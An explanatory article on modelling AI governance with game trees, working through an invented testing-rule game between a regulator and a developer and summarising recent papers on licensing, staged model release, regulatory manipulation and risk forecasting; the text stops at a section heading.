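# Game trees for modelling sequential decisions by AI developers and regulators

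## What a game tree is and what it can show about AI regulation

A game tree, also called an extensive-form game, is a diagram of a situation in which several parties, called players, make decisions and each player's result depends on what the others do. It shows the order of the moves, what each player knows when it moves, any chance events, and how much each player values each possible outcome. In work on AI governance, the players are usually companies that develop AI models, their regulators, and rival companies or states.

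Game trees suit regulation because regulation happens in steps. An agency announces a rule, a developer decides whether to comply, and the agency then decides whether to punish a breach. The developer's decision depends on how it expects the agency to respond to a breach, and an agency that understands this will write its rule accordingly.

### The parts of a tree

Suppose a lab needs a licence to release a new model. The lab moves first and either applies or stays out. If it applies, the regulator sees the application and either grants or refuses the licence. Each point where a player chooses is a decision node, with a line called a branch leading out of it for each available action. Play follows the branches until it reaches an end point. Each end point has a payoff for each player, a number for how much that player values the outcome.

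*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) uses the American Federal Aviation Administration, Food and Drug Administration and Nuclear Regulatory Commission to illustrate how licensing could apply to the most capable AI models. The Federal Aviation Administration issues one approval for an aircraft's design and another for manufacturing copies of it. A similar scheme for AI would add a second decision by the regulator to the game tree, and a lab would have to consider the later approval when it sought the earlier one.

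Some things that matter to the outcome are nobody's choice. Once the lab has its licence and releases the model, a serious accident may or may not follow. A chance node represents this: its branches carry probabilities, and no player controls which one play follows. With a chance node after the grant, the licence game looks like this:

```
Lab ─┬─ stays out ── no application
     └─ applies ── Regulator ─┬─ refuses ── refusal
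                              └─ grants ── Chance ─┬─ accident (p)

└─ no accident (1 − p)
```

Granting has an uncertain outcome, so the regulator compares it with refusing by its expected payoff, the average of the possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. The regulator's payoff is *a* if it grants and an accident follows, *b* if it grants and none does, and *r* if it refuses, where *a* is the lowest and *b* the highest. If the probability of an accident is *p*, the expected payoff from granting is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*. Granting is better when this exceeds *r*, which happens when *p* is below (*b* − *r*)/(*b* − *a*). A regulator that finds refusals painful, perhaps because they end in court, has a low *r* and will accept a larger risk of accident. The textbook section *Representations of Games*, in Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents, applies the same averaging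 at every chance node, working up the tree from the end points.

Averaging payoffs makes sense only if their sizes are meaningful. In a tree without chance nodes, ranking the outcomes is often enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* points out that the numbers 3, 2 and 1 express the same ranking as 7,326, 12.6 and minus one million. In a tree with chance nodes, those two sets of numbers can lead to opposite choices, so whoever builds the tree has to justify the gaps between payoffs as well as their order.

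### Strategies and Nash equilibrium

A strategy is a plan for what a player would do at every node where it might have to move, including nodes that play never reaches. In the licence game each player has only two strategies. If the lab could apply with a detailed safety case (a structured argument that the model is safe) or with a bare form, the regulator would have two nodes and four strategies. One of the four, "grant if there is a safety case, refuse if there is not", is the kind of rule regulators actually write. The number of strategies grows quickly. Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents describes a game in which one person proposes one of three ways to divide two items and another accepts or rejects. The second person has eight strategies, because a plan must contain an answer to each proposal.

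A best response is a strategy that gives a player its highest expected payoff, given the other players' strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each strategy is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

The licence game can have more than one Nash equilibrium. Suppose the lab likes a licence best and a refusal least, since a refused application wastes money and embarrasses the lab. The regulator is short of staff and would most like to receive no application, but would rather grant one than fight over a refusal. In one equilibrium, the lab applies and the regulator grants the licence. In the other, the regulator plans to refuse any application and the lab stays out. The lab cannot gain by applying, because it would be refused, and the regulator cannot gain by changing a plan it never has to carry out.

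That second equilibrium depends on the regulator's threat to refuse an application, but the regulator would grant one if it arrived. In the *Award ceremony speech* for the 1994 Nobel prize in economics, Mäler called such threats empty, because the player who makes them has no interest in carrying them out. Backward induction, which works from the last move to the first, rules the equilibrium out.

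An equilibrium can leave every party worse off even when each acts sensibly. Mäler's examples were trade wars and excessive pollution. An equilibrium also does not necessarily predict what players will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats equilibrium concepts in economics, like those in mechanics, as tools of analysis, and real players may need experience before they reach an equilibrium.

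### Decision trees and payoff tables

A decision tree looks much like a game tree, but only one party in it makes choices, and everything else is chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the difference with a traveller who must cross a river by one of three bridges. One is safe, one carries a 10 per cent risk of falling rocks, and one carries a 20 per cent risk of cobras. The traveller can study the rocks and the snakes without changing how they behave. If the traveller is instead a fugitive, with an armed pursuer waiting on the far bank, the safe bridge is no longer obviously the best one, because the pursuer can work out that the fugitive would prefer it.

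A lab that uses past refusals to assume a fixed one-in-five chance of refusal is using a decision tree. That may be good enough for a single small applicant. But the past refusal rate resulted from the incentives at the time, so the assumption fails when the regulator changes its standards in response to what labs submit, or when a new penalty changes which labs apply.

A payoff table, which game theorists call the normal or strategic form, does include several choosers. It lists every combination of strategies and the result of each. Here is the licence game in that form, with outcomes in place of numbers and the chance of an accident folded into "licence":

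| | Regulator's plan: grant | Regulator's plan: refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Lab applies | licence | refusal |
| Lab stays out | no application | no application |

The table leaves out the order of moves, which determines what happens, so the same table fits three different situations. If the regulator responds after seeing an application, the lab applies and gets its licence. If the regulator can publicly and irrevocably commit beforehand to refusing, the lab stays out and the regulator gets its preferred outcome. If each side must choose its plan without knowing the other's, both equilibria remain, because the regulator has no later chance to reconsider. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore advises using the table where order makes no difference and specifying the tree where it does.

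The order of moves in a game tree depends on what each player knows when it acts. If two firms fix their plans months apart, and neither learns the other's plan before fixing its own, they are in effect moving at the same time. A tree can represent this with information sets, which group the nodes that a player cannot tell apart.

Sometimes the order of moves doesn't change the outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two suspects each do better by confessing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither confessed. Letting the second suspect watch the first changes nothing, because the second confesses in any case and the first can foresee it. Two charity workers who each want to feed the children of a different city can face the same payoffs, so the dilemma doesn't require selfish players.

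Tables and other one-shot models remain common in the study of AI. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) uses a payoff table for a game among users, developers and regulators. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a leading and a lagging state each choose once between safety and racing towards superintelligence. This one-shot version leaves out the possibility that the leader pauses, watches its rival and then resumes.

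### Questions that suit a tree

A game tree shows how a game would end, given assumptions about the players, their moves and their payoffs. It is most useful when a choice made now depends on one that somebody will make later.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose AI model and a second company that adapts it for a particular use. Regulation sets a minimum level of safety for each. If the first company's minimum is lower than the level it would have provided without a rule, it may choose to provide only the minimum. A legislator who looked only at the text of the rule would expect a weak minimum to do nothing or help a little, because the harm becomes visible only when the companies' responses to each other are taken into account.

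The value of a threat or promise depends on whether the other side believes it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers a state that is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage from powerful AI and wants to convince a rival that it will not abuse that advantage. The rival moves first and can either start a preventive conflict, which ends the game, or hold back. If it holds back, the leading state obtains the advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. Words alone will not reassure the rival if the leading state would gain from exploitation at that last node, so the paper focuses on signals that change how much it would gain.

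Trees also show who gains by moving first. The textbook chapter *Games* describes two friends who want to see a film together but prefer different films. Whoever chooses first gets their preferred film, because the other would rather follow than go alone. Two governments that want a common testing standard but each prefer their own would be in the same position.

In *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), an AI lab moves first by deciding who gets a new model and when. Defenders and attackers of computer systems then respond. If both sides get the same model, the defenders have to keep improving just to hold their position. Early access gives defenders a protective lead, and it is the lab's best policy across the range of capability estimates that the paper tries. Those estimates come from a panel of language models, so the ranking of policies deserves more trust than any particular figure for how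 many attacks early access would prevent.

### Origins of the method

The mathematician John von Neumann laid the foundations of game theory in a 1928 paper. Economists learned of it largely through *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, which he published with the economist Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. In *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994) recall that the book's best results on games without binding agreements covered only two players with exactly opposed interests. Harsanyi thought this case was rare outside military affairs. It describes a lab and a regulator poorly, because both would lose from a disaster.

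John Nash removed the restriction in his 1950 doctoral thesis by proving that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may choose among their actions at random.

The game tree in its present form owes most to Harold Kuhn. He devised a practical geometric version of the extensive form, which von Neumann had thought impossible. Kuhn's 1953 paper "Extensive Games and the Problem of Information" gave a general definition of the extensive form that is still standard.

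In 1965, in a study of a market with few sellers, Reinhard Selten ruled out empty threats by introducing a stricter requirement than Nash's: the strategies must form a Nash equilibrium in every part of the tree that is a game by itself. The regulator's choice after an application arrives is one such part, and a plan to refuse fails the requirement there. Selten (1975), in *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games*, gave this requirement its current name, subgame perfection, and proposed an even stricter one that allows for small mistakes by the players. Selten also states in the abstract that one cannot tell from a payoff table whether an equilibrium is subgame perfect. For example, the licence table above does not show which equilibrium rests on an empty threat.

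### Entry into AI governance

In *SoK*, a survey of machine-learning governance, Chandrasekaran, Jia and colleagues (2021) proposed using extensive-form games to formalise interactions between those who own models, those who build or use them, and those who regulate them. They observed that many of these interactions have a leader and a follower, but that some parties decide without seeing each other's choices, and that many interactions run through several stages. It is hard to draw up a payoff table for such cases.

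In their illustration, a regulator first sets two limits on a model. One restricts how much the model may reveal about any individual in its training data, and the other caps the disparity between social groups in its predictions at 10 per cent. The model's owner then picks its own specifications and commissions two builders, who compete without seeing each other's designs. The owner accepts one of the two models. The regulator checks what that model achieves, imposes fines or grants rewards, and may revise the limits before the next round. The drawing omits most of the payoffs, so it shows the structure of a governance game but doesn't predict how anyone would play it.

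Chandrasekaran and colleagues described several obstacles to extending this approach. The usual solution concepts rely on simplifying assumptions, such as subgame perfection or a game that can be solved by backward induction, so they fit fewer governance problems. Exact solutions may be infeasible when there are many players, when choices vary continuously, or when the game repeats over a long period. Players may also lack basic information about one another, such as how private or fair a model a rival builder can produce. As a partial remedy, they suggested using correlated equilibria, which are a broader class than Nash equilibria and easier to compute.

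Many solved models followed in 2025 and 2026, and several kept the difficulties manageable by having very few players. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) finds a subgame-perfect equilibrium by backward induction, even though a developer chooses from a continuous range of options that can't be drawn as separate branches. The model uses calculus to find the developer's best response as the peak of a curve. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) drop separate moves and let two firms continuously adjust the speed of their AI development, under a shared risk of disaster that grows as capabilities outrun safety.

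## Choosing the players, their moves and the order in which they move

Whoever builds a game tree must decide who the players are, what each can do, what each has seen when it moves, and where the tree stops. These decisions come before any probabilities or payoffs, and can be enough to determine the answer. The testing-rule game, a small invented example with one regulator and one developer, illustrates them.

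### The testing-rule game

The regulator moves first and either announces a rule that developers must test new models before release or announces nothing. The developer sees this and either tests its model before releasing it or releases it untested. If the developer has broken the rule, the regulator moves again and either withdraws the model from the market or tolerates the breach. If the model is still in use, chance determines whether a serious accident happens.

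```
Regulator
├─ rule → Developer
│  ├─ tests first → Chance
│  │  ├─ accident               (1)
│  │  └─ no accident            (2)
│  └─ releases untested → Regulator
│     ├─ withdraws              (3)
│     └─ tolerates → Chance
│        ├─ accident            (4)
│        └─ no accident         (5)
└─ no rule → Developer
   ├─ tests first → Chance
   │  ├─ accident               (6)
   │  └─ no accident            (7)
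   └─ releases untested → Chance
      ├─ accident               (8)
      └─ no accident            (9)
```

The tree has four decision nodes, two for each player, and four chance nodes. Each chance node leads to two end points. Withdrawal is the ninth end point and has no chance node, because a model that nobody is using cannot cause an accident.

Each player has four strategies. A developer's strategy specifies what it does with a rule and without one, so it can always test, never test, test only if there is a rule, or test only if there isn't one. The last looks perverse, but it can't be excluded before the payoffs are compared. A regulator's strategy specifies whether it announces a rule and whether it responds to a breach by withdrawing or tolerating. Two of the regulator's strategies therefore include a plan for responding to breaches of a rule it never announces. A payoff table would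 need 16 cells, although only five sequences of moves are possible before chance moves.

The tree is small because it leaves out many possibilities. The developer always releases its model and can't shelve it or sell it only in other countries. Testing may change the chance of an accident, but it never reveals a fault that stops the release. The regulator notices every breach, and it can withdraw a model only if it made a rule first. These simplifications are reasonable for studying whether a developer will obey a testing rule, but they make the tree useless for predicting whether the rule will drive developers abroad.

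The tree also stops after one model. A tree can stop when the payoffs can account for everything that happens later. For example, if a withdrawal usually leads to a lawsuit, the regulator's payoff from withdrawing can include the expected cost of the suit. But if the developer's conduct in the lawsuit depends on what the regulator did before, the lawsuit contains decisions that belong in the tree. A later breach also belongs in the tree if the regulator encouraged it by tolerating an earlier one.

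### Players and background

A party should be a player if its choices respond to what others do and affect others' payoffs. In the testing-rule game, the public suffers from an accident but makes no choice, so it is not a player, and its losses affect the game only to the extent that the regulator cares about them. Leaving out rival developers is harder to defend, since a developer may well skip testing because a rival did.

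In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) make the opposite choice. Their players are two rival firms, each of which can deploy its AI technology in the first or second period. An unsafe technology does harm *D* to society, of which the firm pays only a part, *L*, as liability. The regulator or court that imposes *L* is not a player, because the paper is about how competition changes the timing of deployment. Firms may rush, because the first to deploy keeps more than half the market, or both may wait, each hoping to learn from the other's experience.

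To work out what *L* should be, Choi and colleagues start with a single firm whose profit from a safe technology is 1, while consumers gain *C*. The firm's incentives match society's when *L* = *D*/(1 + *C*). If consumers gain three times as much as the firm, the firm should pay a quarter of the harm, because a firm that gets a quarter of the benefit and pays for all the harm would be too cautious. A regulator that chose *L* before the firms chose their dates would be a third player and would move first.

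### Which options to keep

The regulator in the testing-rule game can respond to a breach in two ways. The simulated regulator in *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) has five options: leave its rule alone, tighten it, relax it, audit more or audit less. Extra options make a tree more realistic but harder to read. If the regulator in the testing-rule game could also issue a warning, impose a fine or order a late test, each of which leaves the model in use, it would have ten strategies instead of four, and the tree would have 15 end points.

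An option that nobody would choose can still affect the result, so it can be left out of the tree only if removing it would change nobody's choice. For example, if the developer tests its model because it expects the regulator to withdraw an untested one, the regulator never withdraws anything. But removing withdrawal from the tree would also remove the developer's reason for testing.

### Who moves first

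The order of moves in a game tree depends on what each player knows when it chooses, so the modeller needs to find out when each choice becomes too hard to reverse and when the other player learns of it. If a developer must book its testing staff and release date before the regulator publishes a rule, and the regulator writes the rule without knowing those plans, their moves are simultaneous even if the rule comes out months before the model.

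In a leader-follower game, also called a Stackelberg game after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, one player commits first and the others respond after seeing its choice. The leader works out how the followers would respond to each of its options and picks the option with the best result for itself. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, for example, a regulator announces minimum safety levels, and then two companies move one after the other.

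*A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance* (Zhang, Yue and Fang, 2022) proposed an early general model of this kind. An AI firm chooses a strategy for developing and deploying AI to maximise its return, which includes money, long-term value and competitiveness. A regulator chooses rules and standards to keep the risks low. The framework has two versions, one in which the firm moves first and one in which the regulator does, and they usually have different equilibria.

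Zhang and colleagues would let firms lead in civilian uses such as product recommendations, where mistakes do little harm, experiments are valuable and regulators can't foresee how the technology will develop. They want the regulator to lead in military and safety-critical uses, including medicine and self-driving cars, where mistakes may be irreversible and firms don't bear all of the resulting harm. They also suggest that the regulator should lead whenever a system's capabilities exceed a set threshold. These criteria can conflict, as with a very capable model that recommends products to shoppers.

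The choice of leader matters because leading is usually an advantage. A leader does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the same game with simultaneous moves, provided that an indifferent follower does what the leader prefers. Zhang and colleagues assume this. In the testing-rule game, the assumption would mean that a developer with nothing to gain or lose from testing always tests, which a cautious regulator might not want to count on.

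The framework gives general formulas without numbers, and it assigns the lead to the player who should have it. A model meant to predict events needs to reflect who actually leads. A regulator that ought to lead but takes three years to write a rule is a follower in practice. The regulator in the testing-rule game is only partly a leader, because it announces its rule first but decides what to do about a breach last, unless a law commits it in advance.

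### A lab that leads

In *The Oracle's Gambit*, the leader is an AI lab with a new model that can find and exploit flaws in software. No regulator takes part. The lab chooses how many weeks defenders of computer systems will have the model before attackers get it. Zero weeks means an immediate public release. The lab can also impose an embargo, which keeps the model from both sides.

The lab's choice sets the terms of a contest between a defender and an attacker, who move simultaneously in each of 48 weekly rounds. The defender has to find a flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait about nine weeks for all users to install it. The attacker has to find the flaw and build an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. Once a patch is out, the attacker can also study it to learn where the flaw was.

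Each attempt at a step takes a week and succeeds with a probability that depends on which model the player has. A step with success probability *κ* takes 1/*κ* weeks on average, so adding up these times gives the average total for each side. If both sides have Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the paper's average estimates imply that an attacker who found the vulnerability itself has an exploit ready after about 7 weeks, while the defender ships a patch after about 10. If the attacker has only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, it needs almost 12 weeks, so the patch comes first.

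This is why giving everyone a better AI model doesn't help the defender much. As both sides move from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the modelled frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34 and the defender's losses hardly change. The lab's best choice for the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview is to give defenders a 24-week lead if there are two flaws to fix, which reduces the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27. With only one flaw, the best lead is about 12 weeks. In simulations that varied the success probabilities, giving defenders some lead was the best choice in 80 to 95 per cent of runs, depending on which two successive models were compared.

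Anthropic similarly gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser before the model's public release.

The length of the lead is much less certain than its value. The lab's payoff is the defender's welfare minus a cost for each week of delay, which assumes that the lab cares about the defender's losses as much as the defender does. Public data gave no figure for the cost of delay, so *The Oracle's Gambit* uses a range of values, and higher costs shorten the lead. The game also leaves out rival labs. If a competitor publicly released an equally capable AI model in week five, the defenders' lead would end then, and a lab that expected this would have less reason to wait.

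### A release that changes the rules

In the testing-rule game, the regulator sets its rule before the developer releases anything. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) instead studies a regulator that sets the rules of a market after seeing which AI models are available. Two traders, Alice and Bob, then simultaneously choose models to bargain for them. The rules cover what the two sides know about each other, whether they may exchange messages and how many rounds they have to bargain.

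The payoffs come from 80,100 simulated games of bargaining, trading and persuasion among 13 language models. In one bargaining example, Alice and Bob have four models to choose from and the regulator wants the fairest split. Alice then releases a fifth model, which Bob can use too:

| | Fairness | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff | Who uses the new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release | 1.000 | 0.49 | 0.50 | not available |
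| After it, under the old rules | 0.976 | 0.51 | 0.40 | Alice |
| After it, under the new rules | 0.990 | 0.52 | 0.46 | nobody |

If the regulator kept the old rules, Alice would use the new model and Bob would do badly. The regulator therefore switches to rules under which each side knows how costly delay is for the other. Nobody wants the new model under those rules, yet Alice ends up better off than before the release and Bob worse off. Shapira and colleagues call this the Poisoned Apple effect. Someone who saw only the final market might conclude that the new model was irrelevant and cut it from the tree, which would then no longer explain why the regulator changed the rules.

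To see how common such effects are, Shapira and colleagues added each model in turn to every possible smaller set of two or more models. That gave 53,079 comparisons for each type of game and each aim of the regulator, fairness or efficiency. After 43 to 53 per cent of releases, the old rules were no longer the best. Many releases helped one trader and hurt the other, and in up to roughly three in ten of those cases, this happened because the regulator changed the rules in response to a model that nobody ended up using.

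Allowing the regulator to ban a model made this more common. In bargaining games where the regulator wanted fairness, the share rose from 25.0 to 40.6 per cent when the regulator could ban one model. With more combinations of rules and bans, the regulator's best policies before and after a release can differ more. The share eventually fell as the regulator became able to ban many models.

These figures measure how often a release has this effect, but not how often a developer would plan it, because nobody in the model decides whether to release. Studying deliberate manipulation would require adding a decision node, before the regulator sets the rules, where a developer chooses whether to release. The regulator in the model also adjusts its rules at once and knows exactly how the traders will respond. With a slower regulator, the market would stay for a while in the state shown in the middle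 row of the table, where Bob does worst.

### Several national regulators

*AI regulation*, by Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, begins with a game much like the testing-rule game. A government decides whether to regulate, a company complies or evades, and the government tolerates any evasion or responds with stronger measures. Evading here means moving an activity to a country with looser rules while still serving customers in the stricter one. Google, for example, scanned books for Google Books in the United States, where copyright law was more favourable, and also offered the service in Europe. The government can respond by extending its law beyond its borders, and the company can then leave the market.

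Lancieri and colleagues then add other governments, which choose their own rules at the same time. This lets companies reward a country for light rules with jobs and exports, as technology companies did in Ireland. They describe four possible results. Countries may keep separate rules and tolerate some evasion, or agree on common ones. Companies may adopt one strict jurisdiction's standard everywhere, as Apple did when it put USB-C sockets on its new iPhones after the European Union required them. Or countries may insist on incompatible rules, so that companies have to build separate products or leave some markets. For AI, Lancieri and colleagues expect mostly fragmentation, with occasional cooperation. They argue from historical cases and assign no payoffs, so their work is more useful for choosing which moves to include in a tree than for predicting the outcome.

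Adding a second regulator makes the testing-rule game much larger. If two countries each decide whether to adopt a rule without seeing the other's decision, the developer may face any of four combinations of rules. With two options for each combination, it has 16 strategies. If it can also withhold the model, it has three options for each combination and 81 strategies.

Each regulator's payoff also depends on the other regulators' rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that an AI system may cause harm in a different country from the one that built it, so a country with strict rules can still be harmed by another country's lax ones. Modelling all the regulators as a single player would keep the tree simple, but it would assume that they already coordinate. The report points out that coordination has drawbacks, including slow negotiations, less national control and fewer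 chances to experiment with different rules.

*Both eyes open* (2023) models markets in which private regulators oversee AI companies according to targets that governments set. The model depends on the assumption that high-quality regulators affect all companies equally, which the paper acknowledges fails if countries impose different requirements.

### Common faults

Leaving out an option is the easiest mistake to make, because the tree still looks complete. One way to find missing options is to ask what a player would do if it disliked all the listed ones. A developer facing a strict rule might leave the country, as Google and Meta left China. A government that depends on foreign AI might look for another supplier. A commentary in Lawfare argues that American restrictions on access to AI models would push other countries towards openly available Chinese ones, and notes that Singapore's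 national model already builds on the Chinese model Qwen. A tree that ended when the United States cut off access would leave out that response.

Another mistake is to treat a regulator as a single player. The testing-rule game gives the same payoffs to whoever announces the rule and whoever enforces it, but these are often different bodies. The European Union wrote its data protection law, the GDPR, but left much of the enforcement to national authorities. In an article for ProMarket, Lancieri and colleagues argue that technology companies captured the Irish privacy regulator and so prevented enforcement. A tree with a single "European regulator" would have predicted a tougher response to breaches. Assigning the enforcement node to a separate player with its own payoffs corrects this without changing the shape of the tree.

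Modellers may also choose an order of moves for convenience, such as putting the regulator first because it makes the tree tidier. But a developer may release a model before any rule exists, and the regulator must then decide whether to ban something that millions of people already use. Modellers can draw the tree both ways to see whether the order changes the predicted outcome. If it does, they need evidence about what each player could have known, and when.

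## Putting probabilities and payoffs on the tree

Without numbers, the tree for the testing-rule game shows only what could happen. To work out what the players would choose, the modeller has to add probabilities and payoffs.

### Numbers for the testing-rule game

An untested model causes a serious accident with probability 0.10, and a tested model does so with probability 0.02. The developer gets 10 from releasing its model immediately and 7 from releasing it after testing, because testing takes time and money. An accident reduces either payoff by 20. If the regulator withdraws the model, the developer gets −2.

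The regulator gets a payoff of 6 from the use of an untested model and 5 from the use of a tested one, because the public gets the benefits sooner without testing. An accident lowers the regulator's payoff by 50. Withdrawing a model gives the regulator −1, since the public loses a useful product and the developer may resist.

| End points | What happens | Chance | Developer | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
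| 1 and 6 | tested, accident | 0.02 | −13 | −45 |
| 2 and 7 | tested, no accident | 0.98 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | untested, withdrawn | none | −2 | −1 |
| 4 and 8 | untested, accident | 0.10 | −10 | −44 |
| 5 and 9 | untested, no accident | 0.90 | 10 | 6 |

Averaging over the chance nodes gives the expected payoffs. If the regulator tolerates an untested release, it is worth 0.90 × 10 + 0.10 × (−10) = 8 to the developer and 0.90 × 6 + 0.10 × (−44) = 1 to the regulator. Release after testing is worth 0.98 × 7 + 0.02 × (−13) = 6.6 to the developer and 0.98 × 5 + 0.02 × (−45) = 4 to the regulator.

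| Outcome | Developer | Regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Untested and tolerated | 8 | 1 |
| Tested | 6.6 | 4 |
| Withdrawn | −2 | −1 |

A rule changes none of these payoffs directly. Breaking it costs the developer nothing unless the regulator withdraws the model.

### Past rates, test results and expert judgement

These numbers are invented, but anyone modelling a real regulator would have to estimate them. Estimating an accident probability from past accidents requires a rate as well as a count. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with automated driving. Companies must report certain crashes to the American road safety regulator, but the crash counts aren't adjusted for miles driven, so a company with more cars on the road can look more dangerous. A study of Waymo's driverless cars accounted for mileage by comparing their crashes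 over 7.14 million miles with a benchmark for human drivers. Even so, its results apply only to similar roads and conditions, and severe crashes are so rare that demonstrating a difference can take hundreds of millions of miles.

Most AI systems have no measure of use comparable to a car's mileage. For deepfakes, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) instead estimates how many people have the software from the popularity of open-source projects on GitHub. It also corrects for reporting delays of days or months. Many incidents never reach a database, so *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) treats the recorded number as roughly a lower bound. Aviation has the same problem despite its long experience of reporting. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) cites NASA's warning that its voluntary safety reports can't be used to estimate how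 often incidents happen.

Splitting the probability of an accident into parts can help. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) separates the chance that a system fails from the chance that a failure does harm. Failures are more common than accidents, and a company that logs near misses can count the failures its staff caught in time. In the testing-rule game, the 0.10 might combine a 50 per cent chance of a serious fault with a 20 per cent chance that the fault leads to an accident. Testing would then have to remove four in five serious faults to reduce the 0.10 to 0.02, and a regulator could check whether real tests remove that many.

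A new AI model has no track record, so the modeller has to start from test results and convert the scores into probabilities of harm. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe a way to do this, developed mainly for cyberattacks. They break an attack into steps and estimate from past cases how likely each step is to succeed without AI. They then show experts a task from a benchmark, a standard set of test problems, and ask how likely the step would be to succeed if this were the hardest task an AI model could reliably solve. Repeating the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty gives a curve that converts test scores into probabilities.

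The experts follow a procedure called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert makes an estimate alone, the group discusses the estimates, each expert revises their own, and the organisers combine the results. An estimate consists of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lies between them. This is a lot of work. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) required 50 such estimates from each of its nine cybersecurity experts for a single ransomware scenario.

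Murray and colleagues also ran a small check on whether expert review catches false probabilities. They falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a reviewer, who objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one reviewer in a field with plenty of past cases.

In a 2022 forecasting tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier tournaments) answered questions about threats to humanity. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the group median was much more accurate than a typical individual on the 38 questions with known answers. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple extrapolation of current trends. They also underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which experts had given an 8.6 per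 cent chance and superforecasters 2.3 per cent. Accuracy on these questions wasn't clearly related to people's views on long-term risks, so a good record doesn't show whose estimate of the probability of catastrophe to use.

Some modellers now use language models in place of experts. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) proposes a way to evaluate panels of these models. It cites earlier work in which language models' ratings of scenarios correlated moderately with people's but were biased upwards.

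A sensible modeller would therefore use a group's median and keep the range around it to check later whether other values change the answer.

### Chances that depend on the path

Every probability in a tree is conditional: it applies only if play has reached its chance node. Suppose developers test 60 per cent of models, and the accident rate is 2 per cent for tested models and 10 per cent for untested ones. The overall accident rate is then 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.052, or about 5 per cent. A modeller who took this overall rate from an incident database and used it throughout the tree would make testing look useless, because the chance of an accident would be the same with or without it.

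Separate rates for tested and untested models can mislead too, because developers choose which models to test. If they test mostly the models that worry them, tested models may have accidents as often as untested ones, even though testing made each of them safer. The tree needs two probabilities for the same model, the chance of an accident if the developer tests it and the chance if the developer doesn't.

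A survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity shows how to ask for conditional probabilities. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, they estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028:

| Condition | Median estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
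| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material | 0.4% |

In a tree, the last two figures would belong after a decision node where a government or company chooses whether to adopt the safeguards.

Conditional estimates can also remain usable when a forecast turns out to be wrong. Most of the experts thought AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. That undermines the 0.3 per cent estimate, which reflected their expectations about AI progress. The 1.5 per cent estimate is still usable because it was conditional on AI having the ability.

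### Players who disagree about the odds

Game theorists usually assume that all players start with the same probabilities, called a common prior, and come to differ only because they receive different information. Bonanno's textbook *Game Theory* (2015) shows that two people with a common prior may hold different probabilities, and may both know that they do. But their probabilities must be equal if the exact values are common knowledge, meaning that each person knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on.

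The assumption is controversial. *A Note on Bayesian Rationality and Correlated Equilibrium* (2015) quotes the statistician Leonard Savage, who held that two reasonable people with the same evidence may have different degrees of confidence in a claim.

People disagree openly and persistently about AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70 per cent and the median member of the public 35 per cent.

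*Games of Incomplete Information Played By Statisticians* (2019) lets players draw different conclusions from the same data. They can know each other's beliefs and still disagree. The common prior is the special case in which all players learn from data in the same way.

Players can assign different probabilities to the same branch. Suppose the developer in the testing-rule game believes that its untested model has a 1 per cent chance of an accident, while the regulator still believes 10 per cent. The developer then values untested release at 10 − 0.01 × 20 = 9.8 instead of 8, while the regulator still values it at 1. The regulator should use the developer's probability to predict what the developer will do, and its own to judge the result. If the developer is confident because it has seen something inside the model that the regulator hasn't, the tree also needs information sets.

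### The meaning of a payoff scale

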